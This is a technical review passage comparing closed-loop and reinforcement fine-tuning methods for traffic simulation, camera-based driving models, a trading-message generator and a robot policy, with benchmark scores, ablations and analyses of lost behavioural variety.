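In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) train SMART-R1 by putting a reward stage between two rounds of CAT-K training. The reward is the realism score minus 0.77, roughly the starting model's average. On the 2025 test set, the original SMART scored 0.7814, SMART with CAT-K scored 0.7846 and SMART-R1 scored 0.7858. CAT-K therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of SMART-R1's improvement over the original.

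The type of update affected the score by more than the reward stage's gain. On 880 validation scenes, the model scored 0.7734 after the first round of CAT-K and 0.7740 after the reward stage. Three standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the score to between 0.7611 and 0.7701. One of them, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread of rewards within the group. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* also found that standard GRPO made SMART worse, but that GRPO without the division improved it.

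That model, R1Sim, uses a reward that multiplies two factors at each step. One is 1, or −1 after a collision, and the other shrinks as the road user moves away from its recorded position. Oddly, this means a collision far from the recorded position is penalised less than one close to it. On the 2024 test set, R1Sim raised SMART's score from 0.7591 to 0.7675 but a CAT-K model's only from 0.7687 to 0.7688. Some of the improvement over SMART came from a new way of sampling actions rather than from reinforcement learning. On validation scenes, the new sampling accounted for 0.0016 of the total gain of 0.0029 without any further training.

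### Why discriminators become unstable with many road users

GAIL often becomes unstable when it trains many road users at once. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the discriminator's input, which includes everything around the car being scored. Suppose one simulated car drives well while two cars nearby collide. Because such collisions hardly ever appear in the recordings, the discriminator gives the well-driven car a low reward for a collision its driver couldn't influence.

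This problem grows quickly with the number of neighbours, because 5 neighbours form 10 pairs and 20 form 190. To test the explanation, Guo and colleagues trained ordinary discriminators that were given the nearest 5 neighbours, the nearest 10 or all those within 60 metres. With more neighbours, the discriminator's outputs varied more and were lower on average, and the simulations became less realistic.

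Their solution is to split the discriminator in two. One part scores how a car moves relative to the map, and the other scores the car together with one neighbour at a time, giving nearby neighbours more weight. Neither part can detect a collision between two neighbours. With all neighbours included, the discriminator's average output stayed near 0.5 and realism rose steadily. Each car's reward also includes a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it doesn't increase its own reward by making others drive badly.

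On 880 validation scenes, this adversarial training raised the realism score from 0.7836 to 0.7889. Without the part of the discriminator that scores pairs of road users, the training lowered the realism score to 0.7772. The split prevents the discriminator from assessing behaviour that depends on three road users, such as a driver slowing because the car ahead will have to stop for a pedestrian.

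### When the test score was the training reward

A higher realism score is weaker evidence of realism when training used that score as the reward. The model may have become more realistic, or training may have favoured behaviour that scores well because of how the formula weights different errors. In the 2025 weights that Pei and colleagues list, collisions and leaving the road each count for a quarter of the score, while speed counts for a twentieth. A model can therefore score higher by driving more cautiously, even if its speeds become less human.

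Although its reward doesn't contain the realism score, DecompGAIL scored 0.7864 on the 2025 test set, against 0.7858 for SMART-R1 and 0.7857 for RLFTSim. (These official scores are about 0.001 lower than the ones Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated.) So a model can reach this level without optimizing the score directly. But Guo and colleagues used the score to choose DecompGAIL's settings, so the method isn't fully independent of it.

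*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) points out another limitation. Each scene has only one recorded future, so the score cannot show whether a model also produces the other things drivers might plausibly have done.

### How scoring reduces variety

Suppose 70% of drivers at a merge give way and 30% go first. Giving way is slightly safer and earns 0.1 more reward on average. A policy that only maximizes reward will always give way. Penalizing departures from the starting model slows the shift towards always giving way but may not prevent it. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Pei and colleagues use, the best policy for this single choice would go first only 3.4% of the time.

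Rewarding agreement with the recordings doesn't necessarily make a model reproduce the mix of behaviour in them. Suppose 70% of drivers give way, and the score is the probability that the model gave to what the recorded driver did. A model that matches the drivers scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that always gives way scores 0.70. The realism score is less extreme, because it multiplies probabilities within a scene and so heavily penalizes a model that leaves out a behaviour completely. But it then averages over scenes, which can still favour common behaviour.

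In theory, GAIL should preserve the proportions, since a perfect discriminator would detect that too many simulated drivers give way. But suppose 70% of human drivers give way and the policy always does. The discriminator's best output is then 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 0.41, for giving way and 1 for going first. The policy never goes first, so it never receives the very large reward for doing so.

After training, R1Sim's probabilities were concentrated on fewer movements in both easy and hard scenes. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* interprets this as lower uncertainty, but it could also be a sign of lost variety.

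Hwang and colleagues measured variety directly with *Cross-Pair Diversity* (CPD), the average distance between road users' positions in two rollouts of the same scene, scaled by type of road user. The table shows results on 4% of the validation scenes. One method, RoaD, uses the model's rollouts that stay closest to the recording as new demonstrations.

| Model | Realism score | CPD | Change in CPD from starting model |
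|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.1655 | |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.1491 | −10% |
| SMART with RoaD | 0.7847 | 0.1585 | −4% |
| SMART with RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 0.1510 | −9% |
| SMART with DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 0.1420 | −14% |
| Flow-ERD's starting model | 0.7836 | 0.1858 | |
| Flow-ERD, *β* = 1 | 0.7876 | 0.1684 | −9% |
| Flow-ERD, *β* = 0.99 | 0.7869 | 0.1828 | −2% |

Every method made the simulations more realistic and less varied. CAT-K lost as much variety as RLFTSim, so the loss isn't limited to methods that use rewards or discriminators. Some of the lost variety may have been error, because a model whose cars drift off course also has a high CPD. One version of Flow-ERD's starting model let cars slide sideways and had the highest CPD of all, 0.2046.

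### Keeping rare behaviour

Flow-ERD's training resembles on-policy distillation, with the model's own open-loop version as the teacher:

1. Train a model on recordings and freeze a copy of it.
2. Run the current model from a recorded starting point to generate two seconds of movement, replanning every half second.
3. Train a second copy to represent the movements that the current model now produces.
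4. Change the current model so that its movements become more likely under the frozen copy and less likely under the second copy.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 approximately minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which does little to stop a model from dropping rare behaviour. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a reward for *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. This is equivalent to training the model towards

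$$p_{\text{target}}\propto p_{\text{data}}^{\,\beta}$$

where *p*_data is the distribution of recorded behaviour and *β* is at most 1. At the merge, a *β* of 0.5 would change the target from 70% and 30% to about 60% and 40%. A *β* of 0.99 would hardly affect such a simple choice, but it matters more for long sequences of movements. If one sequence is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as another, it reduces that ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

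Two further measures suggest that the added variety is real. The first is a version of CPD that counts a vehicle's contribution as zero if the vehicle collides or drives onto or off the road during the rollout. Lowering *β* from 1 to 0.98 raised ordinary CPD by 0.0202 and this stricter version by 0.0189, so most of the gain didn't come from such faults. For the second measure, the researchers sorted 64 rollouts for each of 1,048 scenes into types of manoeuvre. Lower values of *β* gave a more even mix, and in one example rare U-turns reappeared when *β* was 0.99.

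The starting model also contributes to these results, because it generates continuous movements instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. But when Hwang and colleagues trained the same starting model with RoaD, it reached 0.7856 for realism and 0.1639 for CPD. Flow-ERD scored higher on both, even with *β* = 1.

### Simulated trading messages

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training against two controls. It used a model that had already been trained by teacher forcing on about 48 billion recorded tokens. The model writes the messages traders use to place, change and cancel orders for Google shares. A simulated exchange carries out each order, and the model continues from the result.

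The exchange isn't differentiable, so the researchers trained the model by trial and error. At each step they made 16 small random changes to its parameters, and each changed model continued the same 128 recorded passages for 500 messages. A *critic*, which acts as a discriminator, scored the continuations, and the update favoured the changes that scored best.

The test used 28 trading days from after the training period and compared the distributions of generated and real tokens at each position in the rollout. The original model's divergence from the real data grew 3.1-fold between the first and last 25 messages. After adversarial training, it grew 2.3-fold, and the excess that built up after the first 25 messages was 26% smaller (95% interval 20% to 33%). All ten training runs showed a reduction.

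The controls tested whether something other than the critic's signal could explain this:

- **Selection by luck:** The researchers made random changes of similar size to the original model and picked the best version in the same way as for the trained models. The accumulated excess was 27% larger than the original model's.
- **More teacher forcing:** They continued the original training on the same new data with as much computation as one adversarial experiment. The accumulated excess was 3.9% larger, a difference that could be due to chance.

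Slower growth in divergence doesn't guarantee a better rollout. When Bismuth and colleagues replaced the random parameter changes with GRPO, divergence grew even more slowly but started 75% higher. By the end of the rollout, total divergence was only 1% below the original model's, while the main method's was 11% below.

Longer training also led the model to exploit the critic. In three trial runs, realism improved for 15 to 20 steps and then declined. After 50 steps, one model's error was 25% larger than before adversarial training. The researchers therefore used a separate set of market statistics, which the critic never used, to decide when to stop training. Averaged over these statistics, error on the test days fell by 17.6%, but the error in the gap between the best buying and selling prices rose by 34%. That gap depends on all the orders waiting at the exchange, while the critic received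 only the messages.

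## Tests of complete driving systems and robots

Most of the traffic models above receive exact positions for every road user, and their vehicles move exactly as planned. A complete driving system works from camera images, and a controller turns its planned path into steering and braking with some delay and error. Testing the whole system can reveal failures that don't appear in simpler simulations, but it makes the cause of an improvement harder to identify.

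In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based model called VaVAM in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, so on fast roads it planned paths that were far too slow for how fast the car was moving. The controller limited braking but not sideways acceleration, so when a path required impossibly hard braking, it made the car swerve. Limiting both raised the driving score from 37.1 to 50.6 out of 100 without any change to the model. Replacing open-loop with closed-loop fine-tuning had raised the score by less, from 25.2 to 37.1.

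### Prediction error and driving quality

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of steering networks in the CARLA simulator and compared each network's prediction error on recordings with how well it drove. The correlation was weak, and networks with the same error could drive very differently, which is a reason to run closed-loop tests as well. One reason for the mismatch is that the average size of the errors doesn't show whether they add up or cancel out. A network that always steers one degree too far left goes off the road, while one that alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right has the same average but stays near the middle of its lane.

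In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores can move in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the driver's path over 8 seconds, while its closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort in 15-second simulations.

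| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that receives the route and the car's motion | 86 | 50 |
| Urban Driver, trained in open loop | 82 | 53 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner that doesn't receive the car's motion | 64 | 73 |
| Simple car-following rules | 38 | 76 |
| Rules that simulate 15 options and pick the best | 42 | 93 |
| The same rules, with a network adjusting the later part of the plan | 84 | 93 |

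In one scene, the rule-based planner chose a different lane from the driver, which lowered its open-loop score even though the car stayed safely on the road. The small network predicted the driver's lane correctly, but in simulation its errors accumulated until the car left the road.

The last two rows show that the open-loop score can rise without any improvement in driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues let a network adjust only the rest of the plan. The open-loop score doubled, while the closed-loop score stayed the same. However, the table mostly compares rule-based planners with learned ones, so it can't show whether closed-loop training would help.

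Da Col and colleagues fine-tuned the same network in different ways, which allows a cleaner comparison. Fine-tuning a model called LTFv6 on recorded paths reduced its average error over 3 seconds from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but also lowered its driving score from 26.5 to 12.8.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, found that the open-loop scores of models that plan 4 seconds ahead were a useful guide to performance in 4-second simulations, but the correlation fell sharply in simulations of 8 seconds or more. They identify two causes. The first is that rendered images differ from the ones in training, which an additional network could largely correct. The second, more serious cause is that training scores whole plans against a fixed recording, while a car in use carries out only the start of each plan before replanning.

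Adding rewards doesn't solve this if the training situations still come from recordings. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning on recorded situations to an earlier model, DiffusionDrive. It scored higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, but lower in BridgeSim's closed-loop test (29.8 against 43.3).

Zhao and colleagues also improved models without retraining them, by changing how the models select from their own candidate plans. This raised one model's driving score from 52 to 81. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the new selection rule closely resembles the test's scoring rule and assumes an accurate map. Still, the result suggests that the model was already generating good plans but not selecting them.

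### Perturbed recordings and simple rewards

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo used ALVINN's method of showing a network how to recover, on a much larger scale. They perturbed recorded paths and added losses that penalize undesirable events, such as collisions, and encourage progress. Recordings of good driving contain hardly any collisions, so the perturbations supplied examples of the events to be penalized. The resulting network, ChauffeurNet, handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. The real-car drive was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how much the perturbations contributed on the road.

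In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu, Fu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning that used simple rewards. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered thoroughly, but in the hardest scenes the combined method had over 38% fewer failures.

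Perturbations can still help when rollouts are available. *Lao Siji* trains an adaptation of openpilot on both perturbed recordings and rollouts, and the model scored 0.907 out of 1 on 433 AlpaSim scenes. Removing the perturbed recordings from the final round of training, while keeping every rollout, lowered the score by 0.063. This may be because perturbations cover the area around every recorded position, while rollouts cover only the situations that an earlier policy reached.

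### RoaD: imitating selected rollouts

CAT-K, the method that steers traffic models' rollouts towards the recording, needs a fixed list of movements and a rule for finding the one that leads back. Many camera-based models instead produce continuous plans several seconds long, which a controller then follows imperfectly. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, adapted the idea to such models by removing the separate target:

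1. Place the car at the start of a recorded scene.
2. Draw 64 plans from the policy, each 6.4 seconds long.
3. Choose the plan that stays closest to the recorded path over its first 2 seconds.
4. If even this plan is more than 3 metres away on average, switch to *recovery mode*, which blends it into the recorded path.
5. Carry out the start of the plan, render new images and repeat from step 2.
6. Train the policy to produce the chosen plans from the images in the rollout.

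With time steps *k* of a tenth of a second, the blended position is

$$(1-\lambda_k)\,\text{plan}_k+\lambda_k\,\text{recording}_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\min(1,\,k/30)$$

A plan that is 6 metres off throughout would be 4 metres off after one second, 2 metres off after two, and back on the recorded path after three.

In traffic simulation, RoaD doesn't need its recovery mode because the models' behaviour is varied enough. It matched CAT-K on the Waymo test set, with a realism score of 0.7847 to CAT-K's 0.7846. The RoaD paper's table shows a much larger gain over the original SMART model, but SMART's score there comes from an older version of the metric. When both are scored on the same version, RoaD's gain over SMART is about 0.003.

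Generating rollouts takes a lot of computation when each step needs new images, so Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested how often the rollouts need refreshing. On 2% of the validation scenes, the starting model scored 0.7653. Training on rollouts collected only once raised this to 0.7664, refreshing them every two passes through the data gave 0.7669, and refreshing them continuously gave 0.7673. Scores rose with more frequent refreshing, as one would expect, but the differences are too small to be reliable for a test of this size.

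In their main experiment, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues used a policy trained on 20,000 hours of human driving. They collected three rollouts in each of 8,251 AlpaSim scenes and tested on 920 others. The driving score is the average number of kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road).

| Further training | Driving score | Scenes with a collision | Scenes leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
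| None | 0.444 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| More behaviour cloning on real recordings | 0.422 | 6.3% | 27.8% |
| Human drives, rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| RoaD without guidance from the recording | 0.485 | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| RoaD without recovery mode | 0.503 | 5.2% | 24.9% |
| RoaD, with a second round of rollouts and training | 0.661 | 4.2% | 19.7% |

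Garcia-Cobo and colleagues report that RoaD achieved a 41% higher driving score and 54% fewer collisions than the starting model. The policy in the third row is the most useful control because it was also adapted to rendered images but never trained on its own rollouts. This control achieved nearly a third of the gain in driving score, but RoaD still had half as many collisions. A second round of fresh rollouts raised the overall score but also brought back many of the collisions.

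Some of the gain may depend on the simulator. On another 75 scenes, RoaD raised the score from 0.28 to 0.75 with the rendering method used in training. With a different rendering method, which is still an easier test than a real car, the score rose only from 0.33 to 0.58.

### How imitating one's own output can help

If a policy draws a plan at random and then trains on it, the update makes that plan more likely and the others less likely. Over all the plans *a* that the policy might draw after an observation *o*, these changes cancel:

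$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid o)=0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Without selection, the policy learns nothing on average about which plans are good. RoaD's improvement must come from choosing among the plans and from recovery mode. This is consistent with the table, where the gain without guidance is small.

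If a policy passes a parked van at a safe distance in 20% of its plans, a set of 64 plans will almost certainly include a safe one. If the recorded driver also passed safely, the selection will favour safe plans, and training will make them more common. If only one plan in a thousand is safe, the set has a 6% chance of including one, so the method depends on recovery mode.

Training a policy to imitate its own plans can also reinforce its errors. If all 64 plans brake half a second late, so does the one closest to the recording. If that plan stays within 3 metres of the recording on average, recovery mode doesn't start, and the late braking becomes the training target. CAT-K's targets, by contrast, always lead towards the recording. RoaD doesn't force an abrupt return to the recording, but it can only correct errors that the policy sometimes avoids or that take the car far enough off course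 to start recovery mode.

### Targets from a teacher

A teacher can correct even an error that every plan shares. Da Col and colleagues used DAgger with a trained program as the expert. They first trained this teacher by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator without images, where it received the map and the positions of all vehicles. The camera-based student then drove in AlpaSim. From each situation the student reached, the teacher drove on for a few seconds, and its path became the student's target.

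The table shows average results over three training runs on 441 scenes. The driving score is zero if the vehicle collides, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path. "Error" is the average distance from the recorded path over 3 seconds in an open-loop test.

| Further training | LTFv6 driving score | LTFv6 error | VaVAM driving score | VaVAM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
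| None | 26.5 | 4.34 m | 3.9 | 6.78 m |
| Recorded paths | 12.8 | 0.60 m | 25.2 | 4.43 m |
| Rollouts with recovery to the recording | 32.9 | 0.75 m | 30.7 | 4.92 m |
| Rollouts with the teacher's targets | 41.8 | 1.67 m | 37.1 | 6.20 m |

Among the three kinds of further training, those that gave higher prediction error also gave better driving. The third row uses only RoaD's recovery mode, because both models produce a single plan and so there are no alternatives to select from. The comparison therefore doesn't show that using a teacher works better than the complete RoaD method.

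A teacher that drives better can be worse to learn from. In simpler simulations without images, two teachers with memory scored higher than a memoryless one, but their students drove only 56% and 66% as far between infractions as their teachers did, compared with 90% for the memoryless teacher's student. Robots face the same missing-memory problem when they learn from human demonstrators.

In those simulations, the student needed 6,800 practice runs to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. The student needed fewer because the teacher had already done the trial and error, over 22 million runs, in a simulator where each run takes few resources.

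The ablations in *Lao Siji* also suggest that good targets matter. Its teacher computes a path back to the route instead of learning one. Removing these corrective examples lowered the score by 0.117, most of the way back to the level of open-loop training. Using the human driver's path or speed as the target during rollouts gave no clear gain and added collisions or road departures, which is another case of target mismatch.

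The size of the benefit also depended on hand-written rules that adjusted the plan's speed, for instance to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead.

| Model | Score with the rules | Score without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| After open-loop training | 0.766 | 0.466 |
| After closed-loop training | 0.908 | 0.785 |

Closed-loop training added 0.142 with the rules and 0.319 without them. It improved steering but not braking. The car hit something in front of it in about 15 of the 433 scenes both before and after closed-loop training. Without the rule for keeping a distance, it did so in 76 scenes.

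### Traffic that reacts

Replayed vehicles don't respond to the policy's car, which limits what the policy can learn about speed. nuPlan also offers traffic that reacts by simple car-following rules, but each vehicle responds only to the one ahead in its lane. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, warns that planners based on similar rules may have an unfair advantage in such traffic.

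*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced these vehicles with SMART, the learned traffic model, and retested 14 planners and baselines. Nearly all scores fell. CaRL, the only planner trained with rewards on its own rollouts in nuPlan, scored highest. Its score fell from 93 to 90, while that of the best planner that only imitates fell from 83 to 78. On a set of harder scenes, CaRL scored 82 and the next best planner scored 74.

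One planner isn't enough to show that closed-loop training helps in general, especially since CaRL also has a reward that the imitating planners lack. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the planner is at fault, because the score for replaying the human driver's own path also fell, from 80 to 76. The unfair advantage seems small on the standard scenes, where the car-following planner scored 77 in both kinds of traffic, but on the harder scenes that planner's score fell from 62 to 55.

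CaRL had trained among the rule-based vehicles. In ten lane changes in dense traffic, its score fell from 66 to 29 when SMART controlled the other vehicles. Ten scenes is a small sample, but the result raises the question of whether traffic should also react during training. Yadav and Meisen (2026) tested this in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* by training with replayed vehicles, with vehicles whose predicted movements respond to the car, and with a mixture of the two. The table shows collisions over 6 seconds on nuScenes for different replanning intervals.

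| Training | Every 2 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.49% | 2.74% | 3.95% |
| Rollouts, replayed traffic | 2.38% | 2.24% | 3.08% |
| Rollouts, reactive traffic | 2.24% | 2.10% | 3.35% |
| Rollouts, half of each | 2.18% | 2.00% | 3.10% |

With replanning every second, rollouts in replayed traffic already gave about two thirds of the largest improvement over open-loop training. Results differed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points between kinds of traffic, while they varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs.

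In the first second, training with reactive traffic led to at least 23% fewer collisions than training with replayed traffic, but in the last two seconds, replayed traffic gave better results. Yadav and Meisen suggest that predicted vehicles become passive over time, while replayed ones keep driving as assertively as people do.

Every test in this study used replayed traffic, so the tests couldn't reward a policy for negotiating with other drivers and may have favoured policies trained in the same conditions. Rollouts can teach a car to recover from its own errors even when traffic doesn't react. Testing whether training with reactive traffic makes a car better at merging or giving way would require other vehicles that respond to it.

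### A robot that learns from its own runs

A robot arm can practise on real objects, without rendered images. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence used such practice to train a model called π\*0.6 to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempted the task on its own, and a person could take over to correct it. A second network learned to estimate how close each moment was to success, and the method used these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected. The model then trained on demonstrations, its own runs and the corrections, with the label as an extra input. In use, the label is always set to "better" to prompt the model for that kind of action.

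The labels let the policy learn from a failed run without treating it as an example to follow, which addresses the weakness of imitating its own output. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from practice, human corrections and the labels together, so they don't show how much the robot would have improved from its own runs alone.
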